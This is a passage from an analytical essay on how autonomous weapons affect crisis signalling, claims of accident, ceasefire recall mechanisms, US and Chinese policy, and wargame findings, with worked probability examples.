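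Whether this reduces serious fighting overall depends on how far the risk per incident falls and how much the number of incidents rises. If ten incidents a year each have a 2 per cent chance of leading to serious fighting, the expected number of serious clashes is 0.2 a year. If the chance falls to 1 per cent but the incidents rise to 40, the expected number doubles to 0.4. Nobody knows the real figures, but a government that considers only the lower risk of each incident will overestimate how safe its patrols are.

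### Whether anybody meant the move

When a crewed fighter turns towards another aircraft, somebody chose to turn it, though the other pilot may misread the reason. A drone might make the same turn because an officer ordered it, because of a patrol rule approved months earlier, or because its software was avoiding a collision. An adversary who can't tell which may see a threat where none exists, or dismiss a deliberate warning as a quirk of the software.

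*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave among the ways AI could lead to war. This uncertainty makes it harder for governments to signal to an adversary, and they may end up in a conflict that neither side wanted.

Better engineering may not solve the problem, because militaries have a reason to keep their machines hard to predict. Leys points out that a more adaptable enemy could exploit a fully predictable weapon. Leys also describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017. When DeepMind released games that AlphaGo had played against itself, experts found its strategies utterly foreign. If a military machine made similarly puzzling moves in a crisis, an adversary who could not see their purpose would have to guess whether an attack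 was coming.

An adversary also cannot easily see how much freedom a machine has. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, suggests that a government could show determination by openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation, telling the adversary that no human hesitation will stop the weapon from firing. Players in RAND's wargame used autonomy settings to signal this way. But a ship looks much the same in either mode, so the government has to announce the change, and an adversary who cannot inspect the software has to decide whether to believe the announcement.

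Sacks works through the example of a naval blockade by uncrewed ships, set to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a certain distance. He asks whether the ships will reliably do so and whether the approaching side knows it:

| | The approaching side has received the warning | The approaching side has not received it |
|---|---|---|
| **The ships attack reliably** | Both sides know where the line is, the most stable case | The approaching side has to guess, and may cross the line by mistake |
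| **The ships are unreliable** | The blockade is a bluff that may work | Neither side knows what will happen |

The most stable case requires a government to reveal a lot about its weapons. Sacks thinks the government would often benefit from this, and that demonstrating a new weapon in a large exercise may deter an adversary more than hiding it would.

He also considers the opposite possibility, that an adversary may stay away because it cannot tell what the machines will do. This unpredictability could strengthen a threat, but it weakens the assurance that should go with it, because a captain gains less by staying outside the line if the machines might attack his ship there anyway.

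### How software reads restraint

A clear signal still fails if the recipient doesn't understand it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. One likely reason is that militaries build software mainly to find targets and threats. A program can do that very well and still be unable to recognize an offer to stop fighting.

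Suppose a government has 12 warships near a disputed line and withdraws four as a gesture. The other side's software scores the threat by counting ships within missile range, and recommends a strike whenever the score is above six. The score falls from 12 to eight, so the software still recommends a strike. An officer looking at the same movement might see that the government had weakened its position on purpose and ask what it wanted in return.

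The program might even treat the gap the four ships left as an opening. Sacks writes that designers often program autonomous systems to decide as fast as possible and exploit opportunities, which makes them more likely to escalate where a person would hesitate.

Restraint is hard to detect because it often means not acting. When a battery holds its fire after losing a radar, for example, the sensors record nothing unusual. A diplomat who had read a conciliatory letter that morning might connect it with the battery's restraint, but software that receives only sensor data cannot.

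Developers could try to train software to recognise restraint. They would have few examples, because offers to stop fighting are rare in the middle of a battle, and some of them were probably tricks. An adversary who learned which actions the software classified as restraint could also imitate them before attacking.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. His claim is too strong for software that counts ships and leaves people to judge why the ships moved. People also misread signals, as the crew of the Vincennes did, and software that compared each day's positions might notice a small withdrawal that tired staff overlooked. Software is more dangerous when it gives staff only a recommendation, because they then can't see that the four ships have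 left.

A government that wants an adversary to notice its restraint therefore needs to know what the adversary uses to interpret its moves. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, predicts that intelligence services will put more effort into finding out how rivals use AI at each level of war. A simpler precaution is to tell the other government about a withdrawal, so that a person is looking for it.

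### When a government blames the machine

A government that wants its adversary to ignore an unintended attack by its forces may say that the weapon malfunctioned. Leys's first scenario shows how such a claim could help. In it, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet that is in Turkish airspace and carrying several prominent politicians. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty, and American public opinion strongly supports Turkey.

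The United States would rather not attack Russian forces. It could say that a possible accident neither requires nor justifies a response with force, and call for international inspections of the weapon or for Russia to withdraw its batteries from the area. It does not have to believe Russia to do this. In a real case from 2022, India said it had accidentally launched a missile that flew into Pakistan, and the two countries did not go to war over it.

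Turkey's position is harder because it has lost the politicians and may want to show that nobody can attack it without consequences. Leys cites a study that found people hold leaders no less responsible when an autonomous weapon goes wrong.

In his fifth scenario, an autonomous American aircraft identifies the radar of a Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and the logs that might have explained what each was doing, so nobody can settle what happened. Each government accuses the other, and the fighting spreads.

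The governments are as uncertain here as in the Turkish case, but the uncertainty has the opposite effect. One plausible reason is that leaders wanted or expected different things beforehand. The United States wanted a way out of the Turkish crisis and could choose the innocent explanation, whereas leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to assume hostile intent.

The victim may have sound reasons for doubt as well as political ones. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, from September 2026, reports a warning from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, about AI-enabled cyberattacks. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and the country it attacked might struggle to distinguish any of these from an attack that was ordered.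 Third parties and victims can also make claims about machines they don't own. Iran suggested, after taking the American Saildrones, that their navigation had failed.

### What a claim of accident is worth

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much a government should learn from a claim that an attack was an accident. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate, so that out of 100 such incidents, 30 would be deliberate and 70 would be accidents. Suppose also that governments always say so when they have had an accident, and that 80 per cent of deliberate attackers also claim it was an accident.

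Governments would then claim an accident after all 70 accidents and 24 of the 30 attacks. Of those 94 cases, 24 are deliberate, so the claim lowers the probability of a deliberate attack only from 0.30 to about 0.26. If every attacker claimed an accident, the probability would stay at 0.30. The claim is weak evidence because an attacker can make it almost as easily as an innocent government can.

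Now suppose that the government that fired can also share its weapon's logs. Logs showing a fault appear in 90 per cent of accidents, and attackers fake them in 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. Such logs would then accompany 63 of the 70 accidents and three of the 30 attacks. Three of those 66 cases are deliberate, so the probability of a deliberate attack falls to about 0.05. Logs are much stronger evidence than words here because they are hard to fake. If attackers could fake them half the time, the probability would be about 0.19.

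Withholding the logs also affects what the other side believes. Under the same assumptions, governments claim an accident without sharing logs after seven accidents and 21 attacks, so the probability that such a claim hides a deliberate attack is 0.75. A government that had a real accident but kept its logs secret would look guilty. If no government ever shared logs, the other side would learn nothing from their absence, and the probability would stay at 0.26.

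The starting suspicion also matters. The table compares a government that starts at 0.30 with one that starts at 0.70, as it might if the two sides were already fighting.

| What the other government learns | Starting at 0.30 | Starting at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim of accident, where nobody shares logs | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| A claim with logs | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| A claim without logs, where governments usually share them | 0.75 | 0.94 |

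Even with good logs, the more suspicious government still sees a one-in-five chance that the attack was deliberate. At those odds, it may not retaliate over a patrol boat, but it might over an early-warning radar, where waiting could be far more dangerous. Evidence that would be enough to resolve a peacetime accident may therefore not be enough during a war.

### Why governments keep their logs secret

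Shoker and colleagues list incident sharing among the measures that could build confidence between rivals, but note that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that reveal too much about what they can do. A weapon's log shared after an incident might show how far its sensors can see, what its software recognises and the confidence level required to fire. An adversary could use that information to get past the weapon next time, and if the log revealed a fault, might learn how to trigger it again.

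An accurate log may also be embarrassing. It could show that the machine worked as intended and that officers had given it reckless rules. The attack would then be inadvertent escalation rather than an accident, and the government's first public statement would be false. Officials who do not yet know what the log contains have reason to be careful about promising to release it.

Even a government willing to share information may not be able to explain much about why its autonomous weapons acted as they did. The Defense Science Board proposed fitting such weapons with an audit trail, like an airliner's black box, to explain their actions. Sacks points out that engineers have little insight into how the neural networks inside these weapons reach their decisions. A log might show that the software classified a fishing boat as a warship, but not why. Leys also objects that a report written after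 the event is of limited use if a malfunction has already started a conflict.

Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* proposes that allies agree beforehand how they will communicate and review attacks by each other's autonomous weapons. Adversaries might benefit even more from such an agreement, but they have stronger reasons to refuse it.

A government that will not release its logs can still support its claim that an attack was an accident by making a sacrifice, such as switching off every weapon that runs the same software. After a real accident it would have its own reasons to do this, since the next fault might kill its own troops, whereas after a deliberate attack it would be giving up weapons it probably wanted to use again. The adversary could check at least part of the shutdown by watching whether radars went silent and aircraft stayed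 on the ground. But the government would be weakening its defences in the middle of a crisis, and it could shut the weapons down only if its orders still reached them.

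## Whether leaders can halt their own machines

A government can keep a ceasefire only if its forces stop when it tells them to. A negotiator who offers to stop firing at noon is making a promise about every ship, battery and aircraft his side has sent out, including any that have lost contact with headquarters.

### Leys's submersibles

In Leys's scenario of a war between the United States and China, American submersibles that have lost contact with headquarters keep hunting Chinese warships after a ceasefire begins. One of them sinks a cruiser in the Straits of Malacca. American officials cannot call off the others until they restore the satellites that China destroyed, and China breaks off the talks.

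The submersible carried out an order that was valid when officers gave it. It did not malfunction, and the American negotiators did not lie. China leaves because, however sincere the president is, it gains little from holding its fire if American weapons may keep sinking its ships.

Leys contrasts the submersibles with Japanese soldiers who kept fighting on Pacific islands after 1945. He argues that the soldiers were essentially harmless, so Japan could still credibly promise peace. The best known, Hiroo Onoda, stayed in the Philippine jungle until 1974. He dismissed leaflets announcing the surrender as enemy tricks, and gave up only when his former commander travelled to the island and read him an order to stop. A weapon's software has to be equally strict about which messages it accepts, or an enemy could disarm the weapon with a forged message.

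People who have lost contact with their commanders can still use their judgement. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American institute CNAS, points out that soldiers can follow broad guidance, such as defending a territorial claim without starting a war, and can disregard an order that no longer makes sense. The captain of a crewed submarine might pick up a news broadcast, or notice merchant ships returning to a strait, and hold fire until he knew more. An uncrewed submersible would do this only if its designers had anticipated such signs.

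### The odds over two weeks

Suppose five submersibles are out of contact, and each has a 0.02 chance per day of attacking a ship. Over 14 days the expected number of attacks is 5 × 0.02 × 14 = 1.4. If the attacks are independent, the chance of none is e^(−1.4), or about 25 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 75 per cent. To bring that below 5 per cent, the navy would have to cut each vessel's daily chance to about 0.0007, or one in 1,400.

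The daily chance of an attack would not stay constant in a real ceasefire. It might rise as warships that had sheltered in port put to sea again, or fall if China kept them there. The vessels hunting them would also probably run the same software and search similar waters, so several might attack on the same day or none might. That would make a ceasefire without any attack somewhat more likely than calculated, but the worst failures would involve more attacks.

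A ceasefire can survive a violation, especially if the other side knew it might happen. In the scenario, American officials admit the problem only after the cruiser has sunk. If they had disclosed it when they agreed to the ceasefire, China could have kept its ships out of the area, although the warning would also have revealed roughly where the submersibles were.

Governments once routinely made this kind of allowance. The treaty that ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States provided for warships that would not hear of the peace for months. A captain could keep any ship he captured up to 12 days after ratification off North America, and up to 120 days after in the most distant seas. His government had to return anything he took later, though it could not return a ship he had sunk.

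### What each remedy costs

Designers have at least five ways to limit a weapon after launch. The table shows how far each, applied to the five submersibles with an assumed effect, would reduce the 75 per cent.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Chance of at least one attack in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 75% |
| Recall signal | Reaches three of the five vessels at once | 43% |
| Expiry time | All five shut down three days into the ceasefire | 26% |
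| Geographic limit | Cuts each vessel's daily chance to 0.005 | 30% |
| Stopping when the link is lost | Works on all five | Near 0 |
| Human approval for attacks on crewed ships | Works on all five | Near 0 |

A recall signal does little to weaken a weapon in combat, because the weapon keeps fighting until the order arrives, but the weapon must be able to receive it. Seawater blocks most radio, so a submersible must come near the surface or trail an antenna, which makes it easier to find. Navies can send very low frequency signals from shore to submarines near the surface without using satellites, so a real navy might have less trouble sending a recall than the one in Leys's scenario. Officials would still need to know that the order had arrived before they could honestly promise a ceasefire, and a submersible that transmitted a reply might reveal its position.

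A weapon with an expiry time shuts itself down after a set period, even if nobody can reach it. A 1907 Hague convention already requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. An expiry time helps diplomacy because a government can name the date when the danger will end. But it also shortens patrols. A submersible that needs five days to reach its station and expires after seven has only two days there. An enemy who learns the period can also wait in port until it ends.

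Geographic limits keep a weapon away from busy or sensitive waters, but they also give enemy ships a safe place to shelter. They also depend on accurate navigation, and a submerged vessel cannot receive satellite positioning signals, so its estimate of its position drifts. If the error grew by a kilometre a day, the vessel could be 14 kilometres off after two weeks, and the navy would need at least that much margin inside the boundary. In Leys's scenario, the submersibles have orders to patrol the South China Sea, yet the cruiser sinks in the Straits of Malacca, which lie outside it.

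Officers could also let software attack small drones on its own but require a person's approval for targets above a set threshold, such as any crewed ship or anything near nuclear forces. This would spare people most of the decisions. In the earlier worked example, the two sides fight 50 engagements in 100 minutes. If one in ten crossed the threshold, an officer would have five decisions to make, averaging 20 minutes each. An enemy could exploit the rule by putting a few sailors aboard its most valuable vessels. The software would also have to recognise which targets need approval, and if it mistook a crewed boat for a drone, it would attack without approval. Submersibles that hunt only warships would need approval for every attack, so they could not attack at all once out of contact.

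The rule that a machine should stop when it loses its link has a precedent in the late 1950s. American bomber crews who took off on a warning of war were to turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue, so a crew whose radio failed would have gone home. The same rule in a drone or submersible makes peace easier to keep, but it also gives the enemy an easy way to stop the machine by cutting its link.

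### Recall against survival

Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they expect to lose contact in a war with a capable opponent. Leys describes CODE, a DARPA project in which a group of drones would find and attack targets with one human operator nearby, or with none directly in charge. Such drones would be of little use if they stopped whenever they lost contact, because an enemy could disable any weapon designed that way by jamming its radio signals.

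The owner of military drones has to decide beforehand whether they will stop or keep fighting when jamming cuts their link. If they stop, he may lose a battle, but if they keep fighting, the jamming also blocks any order to stop, and he may lose a ceasefire. A commander preparing to fight will probably worry more about the battle.

A compromise is to let the weapon continue for a limited time after it loses contact, say six hours, and then return. An enemy would have to jam it for six hours to disable it, and if a ceasefire order failed to get through, the weapon would stop at most six hours late. Negotiators could also agree that both sides would stop jamming certain frequencies when the ceasefire began. That would help leaders reach weapons near the front, but not a vessel that depended on a destroyed satellite.

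A receiver that accepts recall orders also gives attackers a possible way in. Leys notes that commanders might protect autonomous weapons from hacking by cutting them off from wireless communication, which makes them harder to control. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system on which American forces depend, and also called for "controllable" systems. Engineers therefore have to build a stop command that works over a damaged network and that only an authorized officer can use.

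Some strategists see a use for weapons that nobody can recall. Leys cites an argument that a swarm with no link to its commanders could deter an attack much as nuclear weapons did in the Cold War, because destroying headquarters would not stop the swarm. He objects that the swarm's owner would also give up a way to end the war.

### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

A pause of a few seconds can stop programs from driving each other on, as it did in the stock market's "flash crash". The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two American regulators that investigated the crash, traced it second by second.

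At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, in an already nervous market, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The investor's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

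At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. (The regulators' explanation of the crash remains disputed, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the market that day.)

The halt covered only that one contract, and many shares kept falling. Some sold for a penny. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices.

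Several features of the market made the halt effective. Every order for the contract passed through the exchange's computers, so the exchange could stop everyone at the same moment and nobody lost by stopping first. Buyers needed little information beyond the price, which they could see on their screens. Officials could also undo some of the damage afterwards.

Forces at war have none of these advantages. They don't send their shots through a common computer, so no outside body can halt both sides at once, and nobody can undo a sinking afterward. The nearest equivalent to a halt is a ceasefire, which each government has to carry out with its own forces. A military can program its own machines to pause after a certain number of exchanges, but an enemy who doesn't pause can use the gap to attack. A five-second pause would also be far too short for diplomacy, since the government in the earlier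 worked example needed 100 minutes to find out what an attack meant.

A pause is also useless unless someone has the job of using it. Without that, a built-in delay only makes a military fight more slowly. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'* (Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras, 2025) argues that machines cannot hesitate in the human sense, because they cannot stop for moral reflection. That may be true, but an engineer can program a delay, and officers can do the reflecting while it lasts.

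### Why rivals remove their pauses

Each government's choice about pauses depends on what it expects its rival to do. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to one government, and the second is its value to the rival. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival keeps pauses | Rival removes pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Government keeps pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
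| **Government removes pauses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The government does better by removing its pauses whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival removes them. The rival reasons in the same way, so both remove their pauses and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

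Now suppose both governments believe that removing pauses could easily start a war neither wants, even if only one of them does it. The value of being the only one to remove them falls from 4 to 2, so a government now does better by keeping its pauses if its rival does too. But if the rival removes its pauses, the government still has to remove its own, so each needs to trust the other to keep them.

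The calculation also shows how much trust they need. If the rival keeps its pauses with probability *q*, keeping one's own is worth 3*q* on average, and removing them is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Keeping them is better if *q* is above 0.5. If being the slower side meant a disastrous defeat, worth −3 instead of 0, *q* would have to be above 0.8. In that case, a government could agree completely about the shared danger and still remove its pauses because it was only 70 per cent sure that its rival would keep its own.

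Robert Work, the former American deputy defense secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if a competitor's machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. The CNAS researchers warn that this pressure could lead militaries to remove people from decisions even when they would rather not. They add that pressure to field untested systems has historically been highest just before and during wars. Two governments might therefore keep their pauses in peacetime but drop them in a crisis.

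The CNAS researchers, who don't describe the competition as a fervent arms race, expect militaries to have strong reasons of their own to want reliable weapons, which would favour keeping some pauses. For example, a ship's captain doesn't want to lose control of his own drones, whatever the rival does.

Trust is hard to build because a pause is a software setting, which satellites cannot photograph as they can a missile silo. Even if inspectors read the code, its owner could load a different version after they left. During patrols, each side could watch how long the other's machines wait before reacting. Years of consistent behaviour would be some evidence, but only weak evidence about wartime, when the owner may use other settings.

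### American policy

The main American rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean a person has to approve each attack. The 2023 version also calls for weapons that complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. This sets a general time and geographic limit, but no fixed number of hours or kilometres. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original version listed poor communications among the failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

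The Department of Defense explained in 2023 that some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon does not disclose the results of these reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver of the process within 30 days, according to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. Reporting to Congress helps domestic oversight, but a foreign government cannot learn from it whether a particular American submersible can receive a recall order.

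In June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House memorandum containing the order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Recalling a weapon would count, but so might correcting its software after it returned, because the definition has no time limit. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what the Pentagon would do if the changes shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

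The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version seems to have become public by early December, although the Pentagon may have one. In April 2026 it had revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reporters read that doctrine, and their story, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that its writers expect a move from people starting attacks to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They say the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but they also warn against relying on AI without human oversight.

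A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice and the doctrine passage is about the future, so both statements can be true. The official's wording also resembles an approval threshold, but without a definition of "critical", nobody outside the Pentagon can tell which decisions it covers.

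An officer cannot recall a system in time if nobody is watching it, and monitoring is a weak point in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

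The Pentagon is trying to field more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which MeriTalk expected to take about a year to create (*Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set the first deadlines. A single command could make recall procedures more consistent across the services, or it could mainly speed up purchases.

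### Chinese policy and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

China sets out its position mostly at the United Nations. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control and that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation, The Straits Times reported. A paper China submitted to UN talks in 2018 dealt directly with stopping a weapon. It listed five characteristics of the lethal autonomous weapons that concerned China, including that nobody could terminate the device once it had started.

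A ban based on that list would be narrow because it would not cover a weapon with a working stop command, even if the weapon chose and attacked every target by itself. It might not cover Leys's submersibles either, since the United States could call them off after repairing its satellites. American officials also have trouble with definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

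The one joint commitment the United States and China have made about human control concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees an echo of this in China's account of the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, which included the broader statement that AI "must be kept under human control".

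The 2024 statement is useful because each leader told the other, in public, that a machine would not make this decision. It does not cover conventional weapons, so Leys's submersibles would comply with it fully. It also does not cover the software that detects a missile launch or recommends a response, and a president who acts on a false warning from that software is still a human making the decision. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

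Biden and Xi did not define human control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has called for a shared definition, because otherwise both governments could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The two leaders also did not agree on a way for either government to check the other's systems.

The two presidents also did not address conventional attacks on nuclear forces. A submersible with orders to sink any Chinese navy ship might sink a submarine that carried nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders might see this as the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces, and American officials would have to persuade them otherwise while the remaining submersibles were still searching for targets. A person in Beijing would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Xi had affirmed.

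## What wargames and experiments have found

In a wargame, people make decisions for the sides in an invented conflict, sometimes in ways its designer did not foresee. In a survey experiment, which is simpler, researchers give people slightly different versions of a story and compare what each group says it would do. Both methods have produced some evidence on how people react to machines in a crisis, though the participants know that nobody will die. Researchers have also replaced the human players in wargames with language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

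### RAND's game of 2020

RAND's wargame was set in a future where China is the strongest power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it. All four have autonomous weapons and other military AI. Yuna Wong, who led the study, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if decisions were made that fast.

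In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, according to RAND. Wong recalls that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. But the fighting also killed people, and Wong says the game changed after the first deaths.

Players used autonomy settings to show resolve. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an adversary better than uncrewed ones, as Sterbenz and Trager would expect. But it also found that replacing crewed forces with machines may not signal a weaker commitment to an ally. This is weak evidence against Leys's Korean scenario, in which robot sentries make South Korea doubt American protection.

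A single exploratory game can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. A team that played this scenario once could see escalation even if it would occur in only one game in 20. The result also depends on how the designers expected the machines to behave. If they assume that an autonomous aircraft fires at the first sign of danger, fast escalation is partly built into the game. RAND recommended more games at the operational and strategic levels.

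*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), another RAND project from the same year, put fully autonomous combat vehicles into a tabletop game. The game was about how the vehicles would perform in a fight between small army units, so it has little bearing on how governments would respond.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

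Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) tested how much deaths matter by running one scenario with seven teams and changing a single detail. The 28 players, in teams of three to five, had military experience, and half had worked with drones or air defences. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

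None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. Seven games is a small sample, but Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. The officers preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

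The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But their plans still included diplomatic protests, a show of force, fighter escorts for later flights and a threat to strike next time, because they feared that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft.

On one of the teams that lost a crew, an officer proposed moving forces into position first and striking only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. This would have given Katunia the kind of pause that George recommended. The officer's teammates overruled him and chose to strike without delay, but they limited the strike to a single missile site rather than the larger targets that one of them wanted.

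Lin-Greenberg opens with two real incidents that fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia did not visibly retaliate. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is less controlled than the games, because a second incident in two months might have provoked a stronger response even if it had also involved a drone.

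The experiments support Leys's guess that crises over machines would be less dangerous. They also give some support to his guess that such crises would be more common. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation.

The drones in the scenario were also remotely piloted, and each team had to respond to only one loss. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. In the earlier example of fast fighting, a government might lose dozens of drones before it received its first answer. Its leaders would then have to decide whether to treat the loss of a whole fleet as only a loss of machines.

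### When the rival's AI is a mystery

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) objected that earlier wargames about AI had illustrated the danger of escalation without testing it. In early 2023 it ran two games as an experiment with 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a dispute at sea with another nuclear power, Purple State.

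CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. Everything else was the same. The crisis began as a standoff, escalated to a limited strike that killed four Green advisers, and ended with conventional attacks across the theatre, including on Green's early-warning radars.

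In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The average severity of the responses did not differ significantly between the groups, but the mix did. The informed group chose the mildest kind of response ten times and the uninformed group four times. Mid-range responses made up 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices and 36 per cent of the informed group's. CSIS thinks the uninformed players were probing to find out what Purple could do.

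The two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in the later rounds. But in the final round, the informed players ordered limited strikes, while the uninformed players chose a significantly harsher conventional attack. Some of the uninformed players argued that a heavy blow would end the fighting sooner.

CSIS concluded that AI does not make leaders more prone to escalate early in a crisis. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it. CSIS suggests adding a version in which the rival has no AI. The groups were also small, with about 15 players in each. At that size, a standard test would usually miss a difference smaller than one standard deviation, which is a large effect.

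The harsher attack in the final round may also be due to chance. CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups. If the groups did not differ and each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶), assuming the comparisons were independent. Still, a harsher response to an unknown opponent is plausible enough to test again with more players.

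The players' discussions are more useful on communication. The informed group feared that Purple's software might misread extra reconnaissance flights, but thought direct messages could reduce the danger. The uninformed group planned more diplomatic contact and was willing to slow its own operations to make time for it. So experienced officials do seem to want pauses when machines are involved, though play in this game stopped between rounds, which would not happen in a battle.

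### Forgiving a machine

Blaming the software for an accident may make an adversary less forgiving. In a survey experiment reported in *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) had American national security experts read about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident deserved retaliation more if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

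An article in Just Security, an American online journal, quotes research that attributes the wish to retaliate mostly to a desire to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". On this view, the offence was the decision to let a machine fire, so proof of a malfunction does not excuse it.

A government may therefore retaliate even if it believes a claim of accident. In the earlier calculation, a claim supported by good logs left a 5 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose a government would retaliate after 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, 10 per cent of human accidents and 20 per cent of machine accidents. The chance of retaliation would be about 14 per cent if the logs showed a human error (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), but 23 per cent if they showed a software fault (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). These retaliation rates are invented, and the real gap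 may be smaller.

The result weakens Leys's suggestion that a software fault could give everyone a way out of the crisis. It doesn't refute the suggestion, because in his scenario the United States wanted to avoid fighting Russia and none of the dead were American. The experts in the survey were judging a rival that had killed their own troops, so their position was closer to Turkey's.

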